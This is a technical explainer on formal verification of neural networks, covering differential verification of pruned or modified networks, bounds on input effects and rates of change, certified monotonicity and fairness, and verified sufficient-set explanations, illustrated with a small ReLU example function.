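Paulsen and colleagues also tested two identical networks, whose difference is always 0. ReluDiff proved this to within an arbitrarily small ε in less than a second. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours, and DeepPoly could not prove it. The calculation with separate triangles shows why, because that relaxation allows a difference of ½ on f even when d = 0.

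If the bounds from the first pass are too loose, ReluDiff splits the input region. To choose which input to split, it bounds the difference between the two networks' slopes for each input and multiplies it by the width of that input's interval. A verifier for one network might split the input with the most influence on the output, but that input may affect both networks equally. In one example, ReluDiff splits x2, where the two networks' weights differ most, while ReluVal's method would split x1, which has the larger effect on the output.

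The test set had 842 properties of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and for recognizing handwritten digits and human activity. ReluDiff proved 745 of them, and no competing tool proved more than 413.

*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to zonotopes, which write each value as a constant plus a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. Its tool, VeryDiff, propagates three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference. The difference starts at 0 because both networks receive the same input. At a ReLU, each network's unit may be inactive, active or undecided, giving nine combinations. In six of them, the difference needs no relaxation beyond those already made for the individual networks. The other three need an additional unknown to cover the error.

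VeryDiff's best-known result concerns networks that classify jets of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. These networks must respond in real time, so engineers want to prune them by removing some of their connections. The goal was to prove that the pruned network chooses the same class as the original wherever the original's confidence reaches a given threshold. VeryDiff proved this for 77 queries, while α,β-CROWN, a leading general verifier that adds branch and bound to CROWN's method, proved it for 18. On the queries that both tools solved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5.

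That median comes from at most 18 queries, and the two complete tools it compares differ in more than their handling of differences. Teuber and colleagues isolated the effect of differencing by switching it off in VeryDiff. On the jet networks with a threshold of 0.99, differencing made VeryDiff up to 677 times as fast. On one family of pruned digit networks, it let VeryDiff prove that the outputs stay within ε of each other for about 15 times as many queries.

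Differencing is less useful for finding counterexamples than for proving bounds. On the standard version of those digit benchmarks, VeryDiff proved 352 queries to α,β-CROWN's 175, but found 62 counterexamples to α,β-CROWN's 110. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because its attack methods search directly for a violating input. Someone bracketing the effect of an input could take the upper bound from VeryDiff and the lower bound from a counterexample found by α,β-CROWN.

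### Tracking differences between two inputs

The influence of an input concerns one network and two inputs. Both runs then use the same weights and biases, so the last two terms of the formula vanish and

new difference = W·(old difference).

The initial difference is d for the input under study and 0 for every other input. At each ReLU, the verifier applies the rule for differences.

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) describes RaVeN, a verifier for this kind of problem. Its analysis, DiffPoly, keeps linear upper and lower bounds on each unit's value in both runs and on the difference between the two values. When several bounds on a difference are available, DiffPoly keeps the one with the tightest numerical limit. RaVeN then passes the bounds from every layer to an optimisation solver, which looks for the worst case consistent with all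 of them.

In one example, a small network runs on two inputs, one near (14, 11) and the other near (11, 14). An attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 6 but must apply the same shift to both inputs. Whatever the shift, the first coordinates of the two inputs differ by 3 and the second by −3. A unit that computes the first coordinate minus the second therefore produces values that differ by exactly 6 before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the difference rule limits the difference to at most 6, whereas subtracting separate bounds on the two ReLUs gives a limit of 20.625.

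The aim in this example is to prove that no single shift makes the network misclassify both inputs, which requires a lower limit of at least 0 on a score that the solver minimises. Banerjee and colleagues compare three ways of linking the runs:

| What links the two runs | Lower limit |
|---|---|
| The shared shift at the input only | −5.306 |
| Linear constraints from layer to layer | −1.564 |
| The same constraints plus bounds on differences | 0 |

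Only the last version proves the property. As in the second calculation on f, encoding the fact that the runs share an input is not enough if the verifier then relaxes their ReLUs independently.

RaVeN also handles monotonicity, such as the requirement that a house-price model never predict a lower price when only the number of rooms increases. This means the range of effects from increasing that input has a minimum of at least 0. Banerjee and colleagues point out that fairness fits the same format, since changing a sensitive attribute should leave the output unchanged.

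DiffPoly also covers smooth activation functions. If the slope of a function always lies between m1 and m2, then increasing its input by d changes its output by between m1·d and m2·d. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, which gives the rule above. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function from 0 to 1, has slopes between 0 and ¼, so its output rises by at most d/4.

Kern, Manino and colleagues (2026), in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows*, combine this rule with VeryDiff. Their problem comes from encryption schemes that let a server compute on data it cannot read. The scheme they use supports little more than addition and multiplication, so engineers must replace each activation function with a polynomial. The question is how far this moves the network's output. At a given unit, if the polynomial is p, the original function is σ, and the incoming values differ by Δ, then

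p(x) − σ(x − Δ) = (p(x) − σ(x)) + (σ(x) − σ(x − Δ)).

The first bracket is the local error of the polynomial, which is bounded in advance. The second involves only σ, so the slope rule applies. For a digit classifier with four layers of 256 units and the smooth activation function GELU, the resulting bound on the output error was about 0.0003. The classifier's outputs on the test data ranged from −18.9 to 25.

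### Exact search over both copies

All of these tools relax the ReLUs, so they may overestimate the difference. An exact alternative is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU gets a binary variable, 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and linear constraints describe its output in either state. Solving the program can take time exponential in the number of binary variables, and a difference network doubles that number because it has two copies of every unit.

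*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) presents VHAGaR, a tool that uses this encoding to study decisions. It runs one copy of an image classifier on an arbitrary image and another on a changed version, for example with one pixel black. VHAGaR looks for the smallest confidence above which the change never alters the class, where confidence is the lead of the chosen class's score over the next highest. To find this threshold, the solver maximizes confidence over the images that the classifier assigns to the chosen class but reclassifies after the change.

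Most of the speed comes from relations between the copies. In one example, a classifier takes a 4 × 4 image as input, and only one of the four units in its first hidden layer depends on the blackened pixel. The other three units have the same value in both copies, so each needs one binary variable instead of two. The fourth unit's value can only decrease, so each unit in the next layer can change in only one direction.

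The same reasoning simplifies the difference network for f. If x1 can only increase, the ReLU in f cannot be active before the change and inactive after it, so its two copies have three possible combinations of states instead of four.

VHAGaR also runs attacks to find images whose class the change alters. The network's confidences on these images give the solver a lower limit to start from. The user can stop the solver at any time and get a lower and an upper limit on the answer. With three hours per problem, the average gap between these limits was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for the general verifier Marabou. Without the relations and attacks, the same encoding was 78.6 times slower.

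One test blackened a 3 × 3 square at the centre of an image. VHAGaR calculated exactly how confident the network could be that an image was a "2" and still have this change turn its answer into a "3". Methods that only sampled images gave a lower bound about a third as large, so they missed the most confident images that the change could affect. Some of these images may be meaningless noise, since VHAGaR, like the verifiers in the earlier calculations, searches the whole box.

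### Using a two-network tool for one input

The tools differ in which part of the comparison varies.

| Tool | Networks | Inputs | What creates the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff | Two | One | Weights |
| VeryDiff | Two | One | Weights and biases |
| VeryDiff as extended by Kern and colleagues | Two | One | Activation functions |
| RaVeN | One | Two or more | Inputs |
| VHAGaR | One | Two | Inputs |

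RaVeN's rules assume the same weights in every run, so Teuber and colleagues could not apply them to pairs of different networks. Methods that compare different networks are easier to adapt to two runs of one network. Setting x1 to 0 in f gives the network ReLU(x2 − 1) + x2, and setting it to 1 gives ReLU(x2) + x2. Both take only x2 as input and differ only in a bias. Subtracting the first network's output from the second's at the same x2 gives the effect of changing x1 from 0 to 1.

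The method also handles increasing x1 by a variable amount d. Both networks receive x1, x2 and d, but the first gives d a weight of 0 and the second gives it the same weight as x1, so they compute f(x1, x2) and f(x1 + d, x2). In a deeper network, the weights would differ only in the first layer, and only for d. The formula and the rules for ReLUs therefore apply unchanged.

The speed-ups may not carry over to comparing two runs of one model. A pruned network differs from the original by small changes in weights at many layers. When only an input changes, the whole difference enters at the first layer, and it can be large if the input can take any value in its range.

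### Where tracking differences gains little

The advantage of the difference rule depends mostly on the size of the change. When x1 in f increases by at most d, separate triangles give an upper limit of ½·(1 + d), while the difference rule gives d. These limits are 0.55 and 0.1 at d = 0.1, and 0.75 and 0.5 at d = 0.5. At d = 1 both are 1. The difference rule still gives a better lower limit when x1 can only increase, but it gives no improvement over separate triangles when x1 can change arbitrarily.

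For large changes, the difference rule can give a looser bound than bounding the two runs separately. Consider the unit ReLU(4·x1 + x2 − 4) when x1 moves from 0 to 1. The sum rises by 4, so the rule allows the output to rise by up to 4. But the unit is always inactive before the change and always active after it, when it outputs x2. Separate bounds therefore show that the output rises by at most 1. RaVeN and VeryDiff both treat such cases separately.

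Undecided units cause a further loss of precision, because the rule gives only a range for each unit's difference. The network ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) always outputs 0. If x1 rises by 0.1, the rule places the change in each ReLU's output between 0 and 0.1, so it bounds the change in the network's output only to within 0.1 in either direction. With fifty such pairs, this bound grows to 5. If the units were active in both runs throughout the region, each difference would be exactly 0.1 and the pairs would cancel. Splitting the region can restore this precision, but it may take very many pieces when many units switch at different points.

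The results on larger networks are consistent with this. Teuber and colleagues warn that speed-ups may shrink as weight differences grow and ReLU errors accumulate. For a convolutional ReLU network that classifies colour photographs, the best certified error that Kern and colleagues report is 111.4, although the network's outputs on the test data ranged only from −13.3 to 16.4. With GELU, the bound was 18.64, about half the width of the output range. Replacing the activation functions in that GELU network lowered its accuracy only from 77.28 to 75.13 per cent, so a large certified error does not necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy in practice.

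A tight bound on the score may also fail to settle the decision. Teuber and colleagues found that differencing slowed VeryDiff down when it had to prove that two networks always choose the same class. If the original network's two highest scores are nearly equal, even a tiny difference between the networks could reverse the order of those scores. A confidence threshold excludes such inputs. For example, if the confidence is at least 0.9, the highest score leads every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2, so it is enough to prove that pruning reduces this lead by less than 2.2. Similarly, if a lender approves applications when f is at least 1, the bound of 0.1 proves that raising x1 by up to 0.1 cannot get an applicant who scores below 0.9 approved, but it does not show whether the same change could get an applicant between 0.9 and 1 approved.

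## Bounds on how fast the output changes with one input

A difference network bounds an effect by comparing the output before and after a change. Alternatively, one can bound the partial derivative, the output's rate of change with one input, over a whole region. A single bound of this kind covers changes of every size within that region.

### From a rate to an effect

Suppose the rate of change with respect to one input lies between l and u everywhere in a box. If that input rises from a to a + d while the context c stays fixed, then

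l·d ≤ f(a + d, c) − f(a, c) ≤ u·d.

This holds because the effect is the sum of the small changes as the input moves from a to a + d, and every point on the way lies in the box. For example, let f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2, with x2 fixed at 0.2. Raising x1 from 0.2 to 1 raises the output by 0.2, while a rate between 0 and 1 allows any effect from 0 to 0.8.

A ReLU has no derivative at 0, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) handles such points with Clarke's generalised derivative. This is the set of all values the slope approaches as the input nears the point, and all values in between. For a ReLU at 0, it is the interval [0, 1].

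Choosing a single slope for ReLU at its bend can give a wrong answer. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere. But software commonly treats ReLU's slope at the bend as 0, and so calculates a slope of 0 for this function at x = 0. If each ReLU's slope is given as the interval [0, 1], the chain rule gives [0, 2], which is loose but contains the true slope.

Let s be the slope of the ReLU in f, which lies between 0 and 1. The output changes at rate s as x1 changes and at rate s + 1 as x2 changes, because x2 also reaches the output directly. The rate is therefore between 0 and 1 for x1 and between 1 and 2 for x2. Raising x1 by d raises the output by between 0 and d, and raising x2 by d raises it by between d and 2d.

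The lower limit for x2 holds in every context, so moving x2 from 0 to 1 always raises the output by at least 1. A smaller increase, from any starting point, raises the output by at least the size of that increase. A lower limit of 0, as for x1, guarantees only that an increase never lowers the output. If both limits are 0, the output does not depend on the input in that region. This is true of x1 if neither input of f can exceed 0.4, since the ReLU is then always inactive.

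### Bounding the chain rule

For a network with one hidden layer, the chain rule gives the rate in input k as

v1·s1·w1k + v2·s2·w2k + … ,

where wrk is the weight from input k to unit r, sr is the slope of that unit, and vr is its weight in the output. Only the slopes vary. A verifier first bounds the sum entering each unit, for instance with CROWN, which fixes the slope at 0 or 1 or leaves it in [0, 1]. For the upper limit, it then sets each undecided slope to 1 if vr·wrk is positive and to 0 if it is negative. For the lower limit, it does the opposite.

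In deeper networks, the output's rate of change with respect to unit r replaces vr and depends on the slopes in later layers. For example, suppose x1 enters two hidden ReLU units, h1 and h2, with weight 1 each, and the output is 2·h1 + 2·h2 + ReLU(h1 − h2). If t is the slope of the last ReLU, the output's rate is 2 + t in h1 and 2 − t in h2. Interval arithmetic bounds these rates by [2, 3] and [1, 2], which gives an upper limit of 5 for the rate in x1. The rate can't reach 5, because t would have to be both 1 and 0.

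*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids this error where it can. Both rates in the example are positive for every t, so the rate in x1 is largest when both hidden units are active. RecurJac sets their slopes to 1 and merges the two layers of weights before computing a bound. The sum becomes (2 + t) + (2 − t) = 4, and t cancels. RecurJac repeats this step through the network, which multiplies the running time by at most the number of layers. For a ten-layer network that classifies colour photographs, a calculation took 10.5 seconds on one processor core, compared with 2.4 seconds for a method without the recursion.

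The merging step requires a rate whose sign is known. If a later rate J can be anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5, RecurJac bounds the product of J and an undecided slope by the constants −1.5 and 1.5. Shi and colleagues use the fact that the product always lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). Both are ReLU-shaped functions of J, so the triangle relaxation can bound them with lines, which here are ½·J − 0.75 from below and ½·J + 0.75 from above. The gap between these lines is half the gap between RecurJac's constants, and J stays in the bounds as a symbol that can cancel later. Branch and bound can tighten the bounds further, since splitting an undecided ReLU fixes its slope at 0 or 1 in each branch.

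It is also possible to work forwards from the input. Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, use dual numbers, which pair each value with its rate of change. For x1 in f, the calculation runs as follows:

| Quantity | Value | Rate in x1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | [0, 1] | 1 |
| x2 | [0, 1] | 0 |
| x1 + x2 − 1 | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
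| Output | [0, 2] | [0, 1] |

Working forwards takes one pass per input, while working backwards gives the rates for all inputs in one pass per output. The forward method suits problems where a single number, such as the angle of a rotation, controls every pixel. Laurel and colleagues applied their forward method to rotations, contrast changes and haze.

Smooth activation functions need different relaxations, because their slopes vary continuously. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023) present Pasado in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*. Pasado treats the product of a unit's slope and the incoming rate as one function of two variables. It fits a plane to sampled values of this function, calculates the largest deviation from the plane, and shifts the plane up and down by that amount to get sound bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions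 Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) computes linear bounds on rates for many regions at once on a graphics processor.

### Why one constant for all inputs is not enough

Many of these methods were built to compute a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the outputs for any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. If distance means the largest change in any one coordinate, the smallest valid L for a single output is the largest possible sum of the absolute rates. For f, this is 1 + 2 = 3.

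If only x1 changes, by 0.1, the constant gives a bound of 0.3 on the change in the output, three times the true maximum. The bound would be the same for a third input that the network ignored. Using a separate constant for each input, 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, avoids this. RecurJac computes lower and upper limits for every input before combining them into one constant, so the separate limits require no extra computation.

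Other methods never calculate them. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, multiply the layers' operator norms, where a layer's operator norm is the most its weights can stretch any vector. For f, the norms are about 1.62 and 1.41, and their product is about 2.29. The product limits how far the output can move per unit of Euclidean distance, whichever input changes. Tobler and colleagues use such constants to certify that no small change to an image alters its class. A single constant suits this purpose because an attacker may change any pixel.

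The product of norms also becomes very loose in deep networks. Shi and colleagues bounded the local Lipschitz constant of a six-layer convolutional network around each of 100 images. The product of norms averaged about 87 million, RecurJac's relaxation gave 714,189, and Shi and colleagues' relaxation gave 25,096. The true values are unknown for a network of this size. On a three-layer network with 16 inputs, small enough for an exact method to finish, their bound was 12.28 and the exact constant was 12.13.

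### Certified monotonicity

If the rate is never negative in a region, the output never falls as the input rises there. Lenders may want this property, called monotonicity, for income, for example. Singh and colleagues describe a test of Pasado on a network trained on the "adult" income dataset. The network has two hidden layers of ten units and uses the smooth activation function tanh. Of its 87 inputs, 81 encode categories such as occupation, and the test held these fixed.

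In the test, all five numerical inputs in the table below could vary at once, by up to ε standard deviations from a person's own values. For a person with average values, ε = 0.4 covers ages from 33.2 to 44.1 and working weeks from 35.5 to 45.4 hours. It also covers capital gains from −1,900 to 4,060, although the dataset contains no negative gains. For each of 100 people, the researchers bounded the five rates and counted how many of the 500 resulting intervals excluded 0.

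Plain intervals proved far fewer cases once ε reached 0.05. Zonotopes did about as well as Pasado up to ε = 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.6, the number of cases proved with zonotopes fell almost to zero, while the number proved with Pasado stayed high over most of that range. Beyond 0.6, all three methods failed in most cases. Average running times were 0.079 seconds for intervals, 12 seconds for zonotopes and 39 seconds for Pasado.

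Wherever Pasado succeeded and zonotopes failed, the zonotope bounds were too loose. The failures beyond 0.6 do not show that the network was not monotone, because only a counterexample could prove that.

Shi and colleagues had earlier asked whether the score for high income rises with a given input in another network trained on the same data. They varied that input over its full range in the dataset and held all others at the person's own values. The table shows for how many of 100 people each method proved that the score rises.

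| Input | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per week | 95 | 98 |
| Years of education (coded) | 55 | 58 |
| Age | 32 | 40 |
| Capital loss | 4 | 7 |
| Capital gain | 0 | 5 |

Neither method proved a decrease for anyone. The 98 proofs for working hours cover very large changes but each holds in only one context, while Pasado's proofs cover smaller changes across a whole range of ages, education levels and capital gains.

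Exact proofs of monotonicity are as hard to find as other exact proofs about ReLU networks. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows this with a network g that encodes a 3SAT problem. The output of g lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 everywhere exactly when the problem has no solution. Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and considers ReLU(g − t). If g is always 0, so is this new output. Otherwise, the new output falls as t rises for some setting of the other inputs. A verifier that could always decide whether the output ever falls as t rises could therefore decide whether the 3SAT problem has a solution.

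Wurm concludes that existing solvers for ReLU networks can also check monotonicity. The problem is even harder for networks with sigmoid activations, and Wurm says this is why monotonicity checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

For smooth networks, *A mathematical certification for positivity conditions in Neural Networks* (2024) presents LipVor, a method that evaluates the rate only at selected points. If the rate at a point is 0.6 and cannot change by more than 3 per unit of distance, it stays positive within a distance of 0.2. LipVor adds points until the balls around them in which the rate is known to stay positive cover the region, or until it finds a point where the rate is too low. This would not work for ReLU networks because their rates jump.

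Designers can also avoid the check by building monotonicity into the network. If all the weights on the paths from an input to the output are non-negative, and every unit's slope is too, then by the chain rule the output's rate of change with that input is non-negative. The weights of f are all non-negative, so its monotonicity needs no verifier. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that credit modellers commonly use boosted decision trees, which can enforce a similar constraint for each input. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) cites a patent on credit-risk networks with constrained weights.

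A ReLU network with only non-negative weights is convex, so its slope in any input can rise but never fall as that input increases. It therefore cannot represent diminishing returns, such as an income effect that levels off. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) avoids this limit by taking the minimum of several monotone branches, each of which starts from the maximum of several weighted sums. It includes a proof that such networks can approximate monotone functions in general. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses a related design that writes a function as the difference of two non-decreasing functions, p − q. The function need not be monotone, but over any box of inputs its value is at least p at the lower corner minus q at the upper corner, and at most p at the upper corner minus q at the lower corner.

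### Rates or differences

The table compares a bound on the rate of change with a difference network. In the first row, the difference network uses the rule for ReLU differences. In the other rows, the input change is fixed in advance, and every ReLU is known to be active or inactive both before and after the change.

| Function | Change | From the rate | Difference network | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
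| f | x1 rises by at most 0.1 | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] |
| f | x2 rises from 0 to 1 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| ReLU(4·x1 + x2 − 4) | x1 rises from 0 to 1 | [0, 4] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) | x rises from 0 to 1 | [−1, 1] | 0 | 0 |

For small changes, both methods rely on a ReLU's slope being between 0 and 1, and they often give similar bounds. Bounding the rate is then more practical because one backward pass covers all inputs and all sizes of change, while the other method needs a separate difference network for each input.

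For large changes, the difference network can give a much tighter bound because it compares outputs only at the two endpoints. A bound on the rate assumes that the steepest slope anywhere in the region could hold along the whole path. Splitting the path and bounding the rate on each part reduces this error. If x2 in f is at most ½ and x1 rises from 0 to 1, the rate is 0 until x1 reaches ½ and at most 1 afterwards. This lowers the bound on the effect from 1 to ½, which is the exact maximum. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh use the same idea for changes to images, with 30 steps of increasing size.

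Bounds on rates of change are poorly suited to categories. A network usually receives a category such as occupation as a group of inputs, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Changing someone's occupation from clerk to driver lowers one input from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1. The limits on the two rates still give a valid bound on the combined effect, but they must also hold for intermediate values, such as 0.5 for clerk and 0.5 for driver, which don't describe any real person's occupation.

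In the last row of the table, the network gives the same output for x = 0 and x = 1, so if x is an attribute coded as 0 or 1, the network ignores it. No bound on the rate of change could prove this, because the rate is −1 or 1 everywhere except at the bend. A difference network that compares x = 0 with x = 1 proves it immediately.

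## Proving that an input cannot change the decision

An input can have a large effect on the score without changing the decision. Suppose the lender that uses f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2 now accepts an application when the output exceeds 0.9. For the applicant at (1, 1), lowering x1 to 0 reduces the output from 2 to 1. The lender still accepts the application, and would do so for any other value of x1.

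A bound on the score is enough to prove that x1 cannot change the decision here, because the output starts 1.1 above the threshold and x1 can move it by at most 1. For an applicant at (0.5, 0.95), the output of 1.4 is only 0.5 above the threshold, so the same bound is not enough. But x1 cannot change this decision either, because the output is never below x2, and x2 is above the threshold of 0.9.

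The input x1 can change the decision only when x2 is above 0.45 and at most 0.9. In that range, the lender refuses when x1 is 0 and accepts when x1 is 1. If x2 is at most 0.45, the output never exceeds 2·x2, so the lender always refuses. If x2 is above 0.9, the lender always accepts. If x2 is uniform between 0 and 1, x1 can therefore change the decision in 45 per cent of contexts. Its largest effects on the score occur when x2 is above 0.9, where it cannot change the decision.

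### One input in every context

To prove that x1 never changes the decision in a region, a verifier can take the two copies from a difference network and check whether the region contains a shared x2 and two values of x1, a and b, such that f(a, x2) > 0.9 and f(b, x2) ≤ 0.9. If no such values exist, x1 is unused for the decision in that region. Such values do exist over the whole box, for example x2 = ½, a = 1 and b = 0. This counterexample refutes the claim for the box but does not show in how many contexts x1 can change the decision.

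Libra, a tool for certifying the fairness of networks that classify tabular data, measures that share. Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks*. One input is the sensitive attribute, such as gender, and the analysis has four steps:

1. Cut the ranges of the other inputs into boxes, leaving the sensitive input free to take any value.
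2. Bound the outputs for each box with a cheap forward analysis. If every point gets the same decision, the box is fair. If too many ReLUs are undecided, cut the box again, down to a minimum width.
3. For each remaining box with few undecided ReLUs, work backwards from each possible decision to the inputs that lead to it, one combination of ReLU states at a time.
4. Drop the sensitive input from the resulting regions and intersect them. Any context that lies in the regions of two different decisions is one where the sensitive input can change the outcome.

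Suppose x1 is the sensitive input of f, and the first step cuts the range of x2 into quarters. For x2 between 0 and ¼, interval bounds place the output between 0 and ½, so the lender always refuses. The other three boxes need the backward step. When the ReLU is active, the lender accepts if x1 + 2·x2 > 1.9. When it is inactive, the lender accepts if x2 > 0.9. Dropping x1 from these conditions gives the following result:

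| Range of x2 | Some x1 leads to acceptance | Some x1 leads to refusal | Share of contexts where x1 can change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ¼ | Nowhere | Everywhere | 0 |
| ¼ to ½ | Above 0.45 | Everywhere | 5% |
| ½ to ¾ | Everywhere | Everywhere | 25% |
| ¾ to 1 | Everywhere | Up to 0.9 | 15% |

The shares add up to 45 per cent. Because no box depends on another, Libra can analyse them all in parallel. Boxes that are still too complex at the minimum width stay undecided. Users who want to settle a larger share of the input space can lower that width or allow more undecided ReLUs, but the analysis then takes longer.

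The share counts contexts in which at least one change to x1 would alter the decision. Replacing x1 with a random value changes the decision less often, only 16.2 per cent of the time if x1 and x2 are both uniform. Like a bound over a box, the share does not reflect how common each combination of inputs is.

Two later verifiers also divide the input space. Many units stay inactive throughout a small box, so *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) removes them before checking the box. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) propagates symbolic intervals and refines them where fairness is still undecided. Like Libra, it reports the percentage of individuals who provably get the same treatment whatever their protected attribute.

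All of this also applies outside fairness. In Urban's example of a network that warns of runway overruns, altitude replaces the protected attribute and the other landing data form the context. A map of the regions where altitude changes the warning would be more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample.

### Holding a set of inputs fixed

An accepted applicant may instead want to know which entries on the form were enough to guarantee the result. A sufficient set S answers this question for one example x. Whatever happens to the other inputs within a stated range, the decision d stays the same:

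d(x′) = d(x) for every x′ that agrees with x on S and differs from it by at most ε in every other input.

For f at (1, 1), the set {x2} is sufficient when the other input can take any value from 0 to 1, but {x1} is not, because f(1, 0) = 0.

This guarantee covers only one example, but it lets many inputs vary at once, so it detects inputs that can substitute for each other. For example, if a network computes g(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) and accepts when the output is at least ½, the empty set is not sufficient at (1, 1), because both inputs could fall to 0 together. Fixing either input at 1 guarantees acceptance, so {x1} and {x2} are both sufficient sets.

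The set of all inputs is always sufficient, so only small sets are informative. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member would break the guarantee, but a minimal set need not be the smallest. For example, suppose a network computes max(x1, min(x2, x3)) and accepts when the result is at least ½. At (1, 1, 1), the sets {x1} and {x2, x3} are both sufficient and minimal, although the second is twice as large.

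In *VERIX*, Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) find minimal sufficient sets by testing inputs one at a time. Their tool, VeriX, uses a verifier to check whether the decision holds when the current input and all those released so far vary by up to ε. If the verifier proves that it does, VeriX permanently releases the input. If the verifier finds a counterexample, VeriX keeps the input in the set. In a worked example with nine inputs, the verifier finds counterexamples for the fourth, fifth and eighth, so these three form the sufficient set.

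One pass, with one query per input, is enough to make the set minimal. The counterexample for each kept input changes only that input and inputs that VeriX had already released. Released inputs stay released, so the counterexample still applies at the end.

Each counterexample also proves that some small change to the example would alter the decision, but that change usually involves several inputs. In g, if VeriX releases x1 first, it must then keep x2, even though changing x2 alone could not alter the decision.

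### Why the order matters

In the network max(x1, min(x2, x3)), releasing x1 first leaves {x2, x3}, but releasing x2 and x3 first leaves {x1}. Trying every order is impractical for an image, so Wu and colleagues use a heuristic. They change each pixel in turn, measure how much the network's confidence in its answer falls, and release the least sensitive pixels first.

Wu and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, where each pixel could vary by 5 per cent, and on traffic signs, where it could vary by 0.5 per cent. The table gives the average number of pixels in the set and the time per image. "Complete search" used the verifier Marabou with a limit of 300 seconds per query, and "bounds only" used DeepPoly without branching.

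| Images | Order | Complete search | Bounds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | By sensitivity | 180.6 pixels, 175 s | 330.8 pixels, 106 s |
| Digits | Random | 294.2 pixels, 157 s | 467.4 pixels, 100 s |
| Traffic signs | By sensitivity | 357.0 pixels, 854 s | 385.2 pixels, 858 s |
| Traffic signs | Random | 383.5 pixels, 814 s | 400.2 pixels, 816 s |

The incomplete verifier gives larger sets because VeriX must keep every pixel for which the verifier returns "unknown". The resulting set is still sufficient but may no longer be minimal. The difference is small for traffic signs because simple bounds usually give a definite answer at such a low ε.

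The value of ε also affects how informative a set is. For one image of a "0", Wu and colleagues found that no change of 1 per cent or less could alter the answer, so the empty set was sufficient. This shows that the decision is stable, but not which pixels support it. With larger values of ε, more pixels had to stay fixed, and the shape of the "0" became visible among them.

Sufficient sets often include parts of an image that look empty. To guarantee that a network classifies a digit as a "2", some black background pixels must stay black, because white ones might turn it into a "0" or a "3". Another network estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, and its sufficient sets guarantee that the estimate stays within a permitted error. These sets traced the painted lines but sometimes also included a patch of bare ground at the bottom of the picture, where a centre line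 could have appeared.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, a sampling method that selects whole segments of an image. When they pasted the selected segments onto 1,000 other images, the network gave the same answer every time for only 37 of 100 digit explanations and 15 of 100 traffic-sign explanations. They report 100 per cent for VeriX, but that figure refers to changes of at most ε. VeriX does not guarantee that the decision stays the same under a far larger change, such as replacing the whole background.

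### When the verifier runs out of time

Releasing pixels one by one wastes effort when many consecutive pixels are irrelevant. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX, checks a whole batch with one query. If the decision holds when every pixel in the batch varies, it also holds when only some of them do, so one proof releases them all. If the proof fails, VeriX+ halves the batch and tries again.

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses abstraction and refinement to reduce the computation each query needs. It replaces the network with a much smaller one, built so that any set sufficient for the small network is also sufficient for the original. If the small network is too crude to prove that a set is sufficient, the method enlarges that network step by step.

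FaVeX, the algorithm introduced in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, starts with batches as VeriX+ does. Once a query about a single input fails, it tests the remaining inputs one at a time, because further long runs of releasable inputs are then unlikely. FaVeX also reuses earlier work, since successive queries differ by only one or a few inputs. It starts each branch-and-bound search from the branches of the previous one, and it looks for a new counterexample by varying only the newly added input at the point that came closest to changing the last decision.

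On a digit network with 20 ReLUs, releasing pixels one at a time took 183 seconds per image, while halving batches took 65 seconds. Both methods gave sets averaging 70.9 pixels. FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as earlier methods on networks of this size and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100 ReLUs.

On large networks, most queries end without an answer. VeriX treats an input that times out like one with a counterexample and holds it fixed from then on. FaVeX can instead sort the inputs into three groups:

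- proved: the verifier showed that the decision holds when this input is released as well;
- refuted: the verifier found a counterexample;
- unknown: the verifier ran out of time.

Inputs in the unknown group continue to vary in later queries, which enlarges the region the verifier searches and makes counterexamples easier to find. The final sufficient set consists of the refuted and unknown inputs.

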